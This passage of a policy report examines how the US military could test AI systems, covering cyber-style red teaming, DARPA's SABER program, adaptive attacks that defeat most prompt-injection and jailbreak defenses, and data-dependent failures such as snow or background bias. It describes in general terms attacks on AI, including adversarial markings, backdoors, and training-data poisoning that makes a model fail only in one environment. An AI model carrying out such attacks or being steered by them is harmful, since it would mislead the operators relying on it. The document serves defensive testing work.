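|---|---|---|
| Classifier draws a box | 19 | 11 |
| First unit, which checks only the boxes, reports in time | 18 | 10 |
| Second unit, which also scans the video, reports in time | 17 | 16 |

The first unit reports 28 of 40 launchers, or 70 percent, and misses the requirement. The second reports 33, or 83 percent, and meets it with the same flawed classifier. Testing only the classifier would not have revealed this difference. Testers should also report results for plain and marked launchers separately, since the overall figure depends on how many launchers the enemy has time to mark.

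The relevant parts of the cyber procedure needed no change. Independent testers chose the attack, intelligence analysts described the enemy, and the open stage gave the program a chance to make repairs. The final result was the attack's effect on the mission. Measuring that effect may be even more useful for AI than for ordinary computers, because the National Academies found that it was not well understood how attacks on AI affect the people working with it.

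The procedure works less well for backdoors. The public pictures might contain one, and the National Academies consider it infeasible to test every possible trigger. They suggest making the model fail as a backdoor would, then checking whether a monitoring program detects the failure. Cyber testers similarly use a white card to simulate a server failure. Both methods show how well people and monitors respond, but not whether an enemy has already planted anything.

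### What AI testers still lack

AI testers have no settled scale like the difficulty grades and severity scores that cyber testers use. NIST's taxonomy gives them common names for attacks, but Vassilev and colleagues don't recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends on the use. The launcher test produced a kind of severity rating, but only at the end, and the program had to choose its repairs before then.

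Vulnerabilities in AI models are harder to repair. An administrator can change a default password in a minute without making the computer worse at anything else, but retraining a model takes longer and may make it worse at other tasks. The National Academies found that performance often seems to fall as resistance to attack improves, and that researchers did not understand this trade-off even on standard test data. Training against known attacks may also leave a model open to new ones. If engineers overdo this training, someone who can query the model may be able to work out which attacks it was trained to resist.

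Some repairs to AI systems are quick, such as encrypting a model or limiting how often outsiders can query it. The National Academies also suggest considering "battle reserve" models, presumably models the military would keep hidden until a war. An enemy could not study such a model in advance, but the military's operators would also have less experience with it.

Testers also need access to the model. The Department of Defense wants contracts to give them the model's structure, its trained parameters (the numbers that determine its answers) and the methods used to train it. The maker of a commercial language model may only let testers send it questions. Testers can still imitate an outsider, but a spy who stole the model would know more about it than they do. In a cyber test, testers usually know more than an enemy would, because they receive diagrams that the enemy would have to steal.

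There is also no pool of teams certified to attack AI. The National Security Agency certifies red teams to attack computer networks, but those teams may have nobody who can design a marking that fools a camera from the air. The National Academies expected attacks on AI to develop as cyberattacks did in the early 2000s, with a rush of new attacks before defenses and terminology settled. If so, some of these gaps may close with time, but someone will have to build the red teams.

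### DARPA's attempt to build an AI red team

In March 2025, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, invited companies and universities to help form an AI red team and develop its tools. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) states that the Defense Department has well-established processes for operational cyber tests but not for operational tests of AI security.

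DARPA's main criticism of earlier research is that most experiments gave the attacker complete knowledge of the model and precise control over the image. On a battlefield, the light changes, the vehicle moves and the enemy has to find a way to get the model. The National Academies had also judged that attacks needing unimpeded access to a model were unlikely to be practical against deployed Air Force systems. But they warned that an attack developed on one model can work on another, so restricting access to the model may not be enough. DARPA describes the operational security risks of battlefield AI as "largely unknown," which seems fair.

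SABER consists of two nine-month exercises. In the first, the red team tries to slow an autonomous ground vehicle on its way to a destination. In the second, it tries to make drones fail in missions such as reconnaissance or strikes. Each exercise has four experiments, in months one, three, six and nine. The team uses existing tools in the first experiment to set a baseline, then adds new tools.

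Each experiment lasts at least seven days, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). Many cyber tests last as long, but here the team returns to the same kind of system three times and can work on its tools in between. DARPA plans to compare four levels of access, from full knowledge of the model to almost none. Unlike a single test, this comparison should show how much an attack depends on what the enemy knows. The team must also degrade the decisions of the person supervising the machine, so an attack that fools the software but not the supervisor would count for less.

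The team may attack any part of the system that feeds the AI, including sensors, stored data and the computers that retrain the model. Nathaniel Bastian, SABER's manager, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had focused too much on the model alone. In one of DARPA's examples, an enemy could poison the training data so that a model fails in one particular environment but still performs well on test ranges. A program that tests only on its usual range would miss the problem.

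DARPA measures the red team with this formula:

ARTE = 1/(θ_P·P + θ_T·T + θ_C·C)

ARTE stands for AI red team effectiveness. P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, scaled between zero and one, and the θs weight P, T and C by importance. Suppose each weight is one third. The first attack slows the vehicle to 80 percent of its normal speed, and its time and cost are both 0.6. The score is 1/((0.8 + 0.6 + 0.6)/3), or 1.5. If the team halves the time and cost, the score rises to about 2.14, even though the vehicle is no slower. The team would get the same score by slowing the vehicle to 20 percent of its normal speed at the original time and cost.

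DARPA wants the score to rise by 40 percent over each exercise. A team could achieve this by harming the mission more or by making its attacks cheaper and faster. Cheap, fast attacks matter because an enemy can repeat them. But a program manager needs to know how much the attack harmed the mission, so testers would have to report P separately. The score can also rise because the team improved, even if the vehicle stayed the same.

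DARPA excluded language models and work on defenses from SABER, although the red team will share what it learns with the system's operators. The program's partners include the operational test office, Cyber Command and the National Security Agency, which makes it more likely that someone will use the results.

Those results are some way off. Military & Aerospace Electronics (2026) reported in February that DARPA had awarded BAE Systems $3.9 million to help defend military AI from data poisoning. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks. DARPA does not appear to have published any results. If it keeps to the planned intervals, the last drone experiment would take place around the end of 2027 or in early 2028.

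### Chatbots and attackers who adapt

The Pentagon tested language models differently. In January 2025 its Chief Digital and AI Office announced the results of a pilot by the nonprofit Humane Intelligence. Fox reports in *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets* that more than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts tried out three language models. They considered two possible uses, summarizing clinical notes and giving medical advice through a chatbot. OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine* mentions an earlier exercise, in spring 2024, that offered participants a financial bounty.

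The participants reported more than 800 "potential vulnerabilities and biases," as quoted in Nextgov's *DOD announces completion of pilot to identify medical AI vulnerabilities* (2025). That is about four per person. Clinicians can recognize a dangerous summary that a hacker would overlook. But the total mixes security flaws with biases, and it depends on how many people looked and for how long. It doesn't show how serious the problems were, how often they occurred or whether a patient's treatment would have changed. In cyber terms, the pilot resembled a cooperative assessment without an adversarial stage.

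The office planned to turn the findings into datasets for testing other models. Such datasets help check whether an old problem has come back. But developers can prepare for a fixed set of attacks, and an enemy won't limit itself to those.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) shows how much this matters for language models. The researchers tested 12 published defenses against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model ignore its rules. Most of the defenses had stopped nearly every attack in their developers' own tests. Attacks that the researchers adapted to each defense succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. In terms of the earlier formula, the developers had tried a few versions in S(x), and the researchers searched for others.

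This was not a military test, and an enemy might not know which defense it faced. Still, a weapon may stay in service for decades, which gives an enemy time to find out. The National Academies had similarly found in 2023 that AI defenses built to stop known attacks did not work against novel ones. A red team should therefore be free to change its attacks after seeing the defense, as cyber red teams already do.

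### FAIREST and recovery from attack

Even if testers can't show that a model will resist every attack, they can find out what happens once it starts to fail. Researchers at Virginia Tech developed a framework for this purpose, called FAIREST, for the Pentagon's developmental test office. The Systems Engineering Research Center (SERC), a university research network, summarizes the work in *Framework for AI Resilience through Evaluation of Systems and Technology (FAIREST)* (2026).

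The framework helps programs plan tests of operational resilience and cyber survivability early in development. It sets out eight subjects for testable requirements: degradation detection, root cause attribution, response, evaluation, operator confidence, operator readiness, execution assurance and retesting. For the drone, a tester might ask how soon somebody notices that the classifier is missing launchers. The unit would then have to work out whether a dirty lens or enemy markings were the cause, switch to scanning the video, and check that this had helped. The program would later retest the repaired model.

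Requirements like these avoid part of the problem with worst-case accuracy, because testers can time the unit's recovery without assuming a particular attacker, as they could with the command post's backup display. The researchers also cover hostile and accidental causes, which makes sense because an operator often won't know at first which is responsible.

There is little evidence so far that the framework works. In a simulation of a route through a minefield, a system using a FAIREST strategy encountered fewer mines than one that relied on a degraded model. SERC's summary does not give the size of the difference. Almost any sensible reaction should do better than continuing to trust a failing model, so a crew that stops and takes over by hand would be a harder comparison. FAIREST is a research framework that no program is required to use.

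### One red team or two

The National Academies write that ordinary cyber threats "frequently dominate" the new AI ones, which is a good reason to keep AI attacks inside the cyber test. An enemy who can log in to the drone's ground station doesn't need to fool its classifier. A separate AI team might spend weeks on a weakness that no enemy would bother to use. It would also compete for experts with the cyber red teams, which already have too few.

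The National Academies go too far, though, in suggesting that a zero-trust approach, which continuously checks every user and device, could cover "much, if not all" of the ways to attack AI. The markings on the launchers reach the classifier through a properly authorized camera, so those checks would not stop them. Elsewhere in the same chapter, they acknowledge that an enemy can use camouflage and deception even when cyber defenses are strong.

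People who want separate measures for AI can point to such cases. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes standard safety thresholds for buying AI, a shared collection of benchmarks, and red-teaming before deployment. Shared benchmarks would let the Department compare models, which is hard to do with results from different missions. But a standard threshold for resistance to attack would require testing every system against the same kind of attacker, and a drone and a medical chatbot face very different attackers.

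In a combined test, the team might get in with a default password and never reach the model. To prevent this, test agencies could set aside part of the cooperative stage for specialists to attack the model and its data, just as they often give red teams a login at the start. In the adversarial stage, a single team with expertise in both cyber and AI attacks could choose whichever route looked best, as an enemy would. That seems better than two separate tests because it would show whether the AI weakness matters when easier attacks are available.

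SABER may eventually supply such specialists for drones and ground vehicles, and the National Security Agency could extend its certification to those specialists. Language models would need a different group, since neither SABER nor the AI manual covers them. Until the Department writes rules for these models, a test agency that wants to attack one inside a weapon has to rely on its general authority to run cyber tests.

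## Where the cyber precedent stops: properties that depend on data

An AI system can fail even when no one attacks it. The vehicle-spotting software in the earlier example failed over snow, which its training pictures did not contain. Neither stage of the cyber test would reliably reveal this kind of failure.

A red team looks for an attack that works, and one success is enough to prove that a weapon has a weakness. A commander deciding whether to rely on the classifier needs to know how often it will be wrong about the vehicles the unit will meet. Testers can estimate that only from a fair sample, but a red team's job is to pick the hardest cases. The failure rate it found would reflect the cases it chose, as the command post's 65 percent did. Even a skilled team won't see the snow problem if it works on a desert range.

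Searching for hard cases is still somewhat useful. In its 2025 guidebook on developmental testing of AI, the Department of Defense suggests adversarial searches in simulation when the government can't examine a model separately from the weapon. Such a search might well show that snow causes errors, but testers still wouldn't know whether the classifier misses one truck in five or one in fifty.

### What 300 correct answers show

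Suppose testers show a classifier 300 pictures of vehicles and it gets all of them right. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of 300 correct answers in a row is (1 − p)^300. The testers look for the highest failure rate that would still produce this result 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If a classifier completes 300 trials without a failure, testers can say with 95 percent confidence that it fails at most about 1 percent of the time. When a test has no failures, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives the approximate upper limit on the failure rate at that confidence level.

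The trials have to be independent. If the 300 pictures are frames from one video of one parked truck, the testers learn little more than they would from a single picture. The pictures also have to come from the conditions the claim covers. If all 300 show desert, the 1 percent limit applies only to desert. Another 1,000 correct answers over desert would lower that limit to about 0.2 percent, but the testers still wouldn't know the error rate over snow.

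Adding a few snowy pictures to the test doesn't solve the problem. If 285 of the 300 pictures show desert and 15 show snow, the same calculation for the 15 gives an upper limit of 18 percent on the error rate for snow. The classifier could be wrong about nearly one snowy picture in five, and the report would still correctly state that it made no mistakes in 300 trials.

### The same classifier in two places

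Suppose much larger tests show that the classifier is wrong about 2 percent of vehicles in desert and 20 percent in snow. Its overall error rate is the average of the two, weighted by how often each condition occurs:

overall error = (share of desert × 2%) + (share of snow × 20%)

| | Errors from desert | Errors from snow | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test pictures: 95% desert, 5% snow | 1.9% | 1.0% | 2.9% |
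| Field: 50% desert, 50% snow | 1.0% | 10.0% | 11.0% |

The unit's error rate is almost four times the one in the test report, although the software is the same and the testers calculated correctly. The 2.9 percent figure depends on the mixture of pictures in the test as well as on the classifier. A unit can work out the error rate for wherever it is going only if the testers publish the 2 percent and 20 percent rates separately, rather than just the average.

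### Accuracy lost in new places

Recent experiments have found much larger drops. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a neural network to tell 40 types of civilian vehicle apart in radar images. The training images came from two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil. The network was right 96.8 percent of the time on other images from those scenes, but 22.8 percent of the time on images from a factory area, a city and woodland. Guessing would have scored 2.5 percent.

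This happened partly because the network had learned the background. When Shaya removed the vehicles from the images and trained a network on the background alone, it identified the vehicle correctly 75.6 percent of the time in the training scenes, but only 6.9 percent of the time in the new ones. A network given only the vehicles scored 30.8 percent in the new scenes, better than the one given the full images.

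Researchers have used an older collection of radar images, showing ten types of military vehicle, for more than 25 years. Networks now score about 99 percent on it. But when the vehicle and most of its surroundings were blacked out, a network still scored 73.3 percent using only a thin frame of ground at the edge of the image. Researchers had warned about this problem in 2004 and 2005. A program that relied on the 99 percent score would be buying a vehicle recognizer that may partly depend on the ground where the vehicles were parked.

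Changing the radar's viewing angle also lowered accuracy. Shaya trained networks on images taken at one or more of four angles and tested them on images from the remaining angles. Average accuracy was 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45 degrees. Networks trained at a single angle scored between 83 and 89 percent on other images from that angle.

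These tests are severe, because telling 40 civilian vehicles apart is harder than telling a tank from a truck, and going from bare soil to a city is a big change. Neither collection comes from a weapon in service. But the 96.8 percent came from images that the network had not trained on, so an ordinary check on unseen images would have missed the problem. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of radar target recognition, also reports that models often do worse when the angle, the target's configuration or the sensor setting changes, partly because they rely on correlations that hold only within one dataset.

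Detectors that work on ordinary camera images have similar trouble. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested publicly available detectors on 3,316 video frames from military sites in France and Norway. The frames are private, so no public model could have trained on them. The best detector approached an average precision of 30 percent, a score that combines missed objects, false alarms and how well the detector's boxes fit. The researchers did not run the same test on civilian frames, so they could not measure how much worse the detectors did on military ones. Still, the result shows that a good general detector may be a poor military one, and the researchers concluded that training on military images is still crucial.

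### Finding the conditions that matter

Researchers led by Virginia Tech, working for the operational test office, tried to find out which conditions cause problems for a model. They left a condition out of the training pictures and checked whether the model performed worse. The method came out of work for Project Maven, an early Pentagon program for analyzing surveillance images with AI.

*Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024), from the Acquisition Innovation Research Center, a group of universities that does research for the Department, describes a public version of the experiment. The team trained 31 detectors on overhead pictures of aircraft. Each training set left out one value of one condition, such as one season. The conditions were image resolution, biome (the type of natural landscape), hour of day, viewing angle and season.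 All the training sets were the same size, so no detector could do worse merely from having seen fewer pictures. The team also invented a condition by assigning random labels to the pictures. Leaving out the pictures with one of those labels made no significant difference, as expected.

Leaving out a resolution, a biome or an hour significantly affected precision, recall and a score that combines the two. Leaving out a season affected only recall, the share of aircraft that the detector found. Testers of a similar detector would therefore want withheld pictures from many landscapes and times of day, and from all seasons if missed aircraft matter to the mission. The researchers do not give effect sizes in their summary, so some effects could be statistically significant but small.

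They also report no significant effect of viewing angle, although angle mattered a lot in Shaya's radar images. The sensors and the range of angles differed, which may explain the different results. In any case, a program can't simply copy another program's list of important conditions.

The method requires training many more models when conditions act together. A detector might work in snow or at dusk but fail when it snows at dusk. If each of five conditions has six possible values, testers have 30 single values to leave out but 360 pairs, and each pair requires another trained model.

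A cheaper check is to count which combinations a dataset contains. The team's software for this, CODEX (Coverage of Data Explorer), calculates coverage:

coverage = combinations present in the dataset / combinations possible in the intended use

The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Test Harness* (2024) describes applying the harness to two simulated sets of radio signals, each with 1.1 million samples. One set contained 17.5 percent of the possible pairs of conditions, such as a particular bandwidth with a particular noise level, and the other contained all of them. A large dataset can therefore leave out most of the combinations of conditions a unit will meet.

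CODEX also counts the combinations in a test set that are missing from the training set. In the radio experiment, a model did worse on signals whose combinations were new to it. Testers can use this count to build one test set that resembles the training data and another that differs from it.

However, a combination counts as covered even if it appears only once, and the researchers don't yet know how many examples a model needs. The software also can't count conditions that nobody recorded. A dataset could cover every recorded angle and season, and the model could still learn to recognize the grass around each tank instead of the tank.

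### What testers would need

To test properties that depend on data, testers need several things that cyber testers never had to ask for. The first is a record of the training data. Without it, a tester can't tell whether the test pictures are new to a classifier or near copies of its training pictures. Besides the source and processing that a data card describes, the Department of Defense's guidebook recommends recording when and why the data was collected, examples of the labels and any known limits.

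Testers also need a description of the conditions in which troops will use the system, precise enough to sample from. "Worldwide, all weather" specifies which conditions to include but not how much of each, so testers could use it to justify either the 95/5 mixture or the 50/50 one. The Department admits that there are few good ways to measure whether a dataset matches the intended conditions, and expects experts to judge this for now.

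The testers then have to withhold suitable pictures from the developer. According to the guidebook, it is common to set aside 10 to 30 percent of the collected data for tests. If developers pick that share at random, it will come from the same places on the same days as the training data. Shaya's network would have passed such a test with a score of 96.8 percent. It is better to withhold whole places, so that the testers keep every picture from one town or one range. The Department also warns against making the test pictures too different from the training data, because testers learn little when a model fails on pictures unlike anything it will encounter in use.

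The Department's policy also requires officials to accredit data, meaning approve it for a specific use, as they already do for simulations. As of February 2025, the Department had issued no official guidance on how to do this for AI training data. According to the guidebook, testers will probably insist on doing the accreditation themselves for any data withheld for independent tests.

The system needs monitoring in service because conditions will change. The Department recommends comparing recent inputs with the training and test data, and setting thresholds in advance for when someone has to step in. The desert-and-snow classifier has an overall error of 2 + 18s percent, where s is the share of pictures that show snow. A unit that can tolerate 5 percent error should therefore step in when more than one picture in six shows snow.

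This threshold is practical to use in combat because operators can count snowy pictures. They can also check the boxes that the drone's classifier drew, but they often can't find out about vehicles it missed.

The classifier's own confidence is a less reliable warning. The Virginia Tech team trained a standard neural network to recognize four types of radio signal, then made the test signals noisier. The network's confidence in the correct answer dropped abruptly toward zero, so it would have been confident about wrong answers. Averaging ten networks gave a more gradual decline. Cyber defenders also monitor systems in service, but they look for signs of an intruder, and a change of season produces none.

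Monitoring may need extra sensors and storage that don't serve the mission. Testers also have less research to guide them on monitoring. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center surveyed more than 200 papers on testing AI for its *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation (2023)* and found that they concentrated on what the Department would call developmental testing, and that few considered what happens afterward.

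### Patching and retraining

Cyber testers already deal with software that changes. When a manufacturer patches a program, engineers can list the changed lines and trace which functions use them. Testers check those functions closely and run regression tests on the rest. A patch can still cause trouble elsewhere, as when a routine update restored the command post's factory password. But engineers can compare the two versions, find the setting that changed and put it back.

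Retraining may not change any of the program's code. It adjusts the model's parameters, often millions of them, and engineers generally can't identify which ones affect how the model handles snow, for example. A model can therefore get better at the task the developers had in mind and worse at something else.

In the European tests, Liezenga and colleagues gave their detectors more training on a public collection of drone pictures from Chinese cities and suburbs. The detectors got better at finding objects in aerial pictures but worse at finding them in ground-level ones. The aerial test pictures all came from France and the ground-level ones from Norway, so the country or the weather may have mattered as well as the viewpoint. Either way, a tester who checked only the aerial pictures would have approved an update that made the ground-level results worse.

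Shaya also found that adding radar images of most vehicles from a new angle made a network worse at recognizing the few vehicles it had not seen from that angle. Its accuracy on those vehicles was 9.0 percent, compared with 22.4 percent when it had no images of any vehicle from the new angle. It mistook most of them for types it had seen from that angle. An update that improves a recognizer for most vehicles could therefore make it worse for the newest enemy vehicle, which is probably the hardest one to get images of.

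The average can hide these trades. Suppose developers retrain the desert-and-snow classifier with more snowy pictures:

| | Error in desert | Error in snow | Overall, 95/5 mix | Overall, 50/50 mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 20% | 2.9% | 11.0% |
| Retrained | 4% | 8% | 4.2% | 6.0% |

The new version looks worse on the test mixture, so a program might reject it, even though it cuts errors almost in half for the unit in the field. A unit that never leaves the desert should keep the old version.

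So testers need a rule for when retraining voids earlier results. The Department of Defense says in its guidebook that a changed model and its data "may also need" new accreditation, depending on the change, but it doesn't say which changes would require it. A sensible rule would void all the computer results after every retraining. Testers would then run the new version on the entire withheld set and report each condition separately, which mostly takes computer time. Live tests with a crew cost much more, so testers could repeat them only when the error in some condition exceeds a limit set in advance, or when the pattern of errors changes. The pattern matters because a crew that has learned to double-check snowy scenes may miss new errors in other scenes after an update.

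The withheld pictures also become a less reliable test with repeated use. If a developer retrains a model 20 times, sees the score each time and keeps the best version, some of that score will be luck. Testers can slow this down by telling the developer only which conditions failed, and by regularly replacing some of the pictures. Software regression tests don't lose reliability in the same way, because a function that returns the right answer today will usually do so tomorrow for the same reason.

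A model can also change without retraining. Engineers often compress it to fit a small computer or convert it to run on different software, and the Virginia Tech researchers found that testers then have trouble telling an acceptable change from a serious error. In a simulated camera system, the team also damaged pixels, dimmed the picture, and doubled and halved the resolution. Such changes affected the recognition software's performance, so a new camera might be a reason to repeat the tests even if the model is unchanged.

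Checking suppliers is the other obvious parallel. Since 2018, cyber testers have had to look at where a weapon's computer components came from. For ordinary software, they can list the components and compare their versions with catalogs of known flaws. The equivalent for a model would be a list of its training data, but *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) points out that buyers of other companies' models may know little about that data.

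Testers would learn less from even a full list of training data than they do from a software list. Liezenga and colleagues knew which image collections their detectors had trained on, but still needed new images to find out how well the detectors recognized military scenes. Testers have no catalog of the weaknesses that each collection produces in models, such as poor performance in snow. The list is mainly useful for deciding what to test and for spotting sources that an enemy could have corrupted.

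### Whether ordinary testing is enough

An experienced tester could object that none of this is very new. Test agencies have long tested weapons in the desert and the Arctic. If the Army tested its trucks mostly on roads but drove them mostly through mud in the war, the figure of 800 miles between failures would be wrong too. Statisticians have methods for choosing test conditions efficiently, and good testers already report results for each condition separately.

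Much of this is right. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) accepts that the engineering principles behind earlier Air Force tests apply equally to AI. We don't need a new theory to see that a classifier meant for winter use should be tested in snow. Programs that sampled the right conditions and reported the results for each separately would avoid the mistake in the desert-and-snow table without any special rules for AI.

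But mud affects every truck of the same design in the same way, while snow can be hard for one classifier and easy for another with the same code, depending on the pictures each one trained on. An ordinary test plan lists the conditions in the world. To test a model, testers also have to know how those conditions differ from the training data, so they need records of that data, which traditional test plans did not call for.

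Ordinary testing also relies on estimating performance between tested conditions. If a truck runs well at 0 and at 40 degrees Celsius, engineers have physical reasons to expect it to run at 20. The Department of Defense argues that no comparable theory exists for trained models, which can react sharply to small changes, so test points have to be closer together and cover a wider range. Shaya's results only partly support this. Accuracy fell fairly steadily as the angle moved away from the training data, so testers could have made a rough forecast. But training on both sides of a gap barely helped. With the same total number of training images, a network trained at 30 degrees scored 71.0 percent at 45 degrees, and one trained at 30 and 60 degrees scored 71.3 percent.

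More test points cost money. Suppose a drone has to work over five kinds of terrain, in four seasons, at four times of day and from three heights. That makes 240 combinations, and 300 independent pictures of each would come to 72,000. Testers could cover every pair of conditions, such as forest with dusk, with 20 well-chosen combinations and 6,000 pictures, but they would be assuming that no serious failure requires three conditions at once.

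Simulation can supply some of the missing conditions. Ngu, Taparia and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Distribution Shift*, created simulated aerial pictures in six kinds of weather for this purpose. In a driving simulation, the Virginia Tech team reached a set level of certainty about a vision system's requirements with 17 tests, most of them simple, at a total cost of 1.61 units. Using only the most realistic simulation took 10 tests but cost 4.34 units. But simulated snow may lack whatever in real snow confuses a classifier, so testers would still have to take the drone somewhere cold and compare the results.
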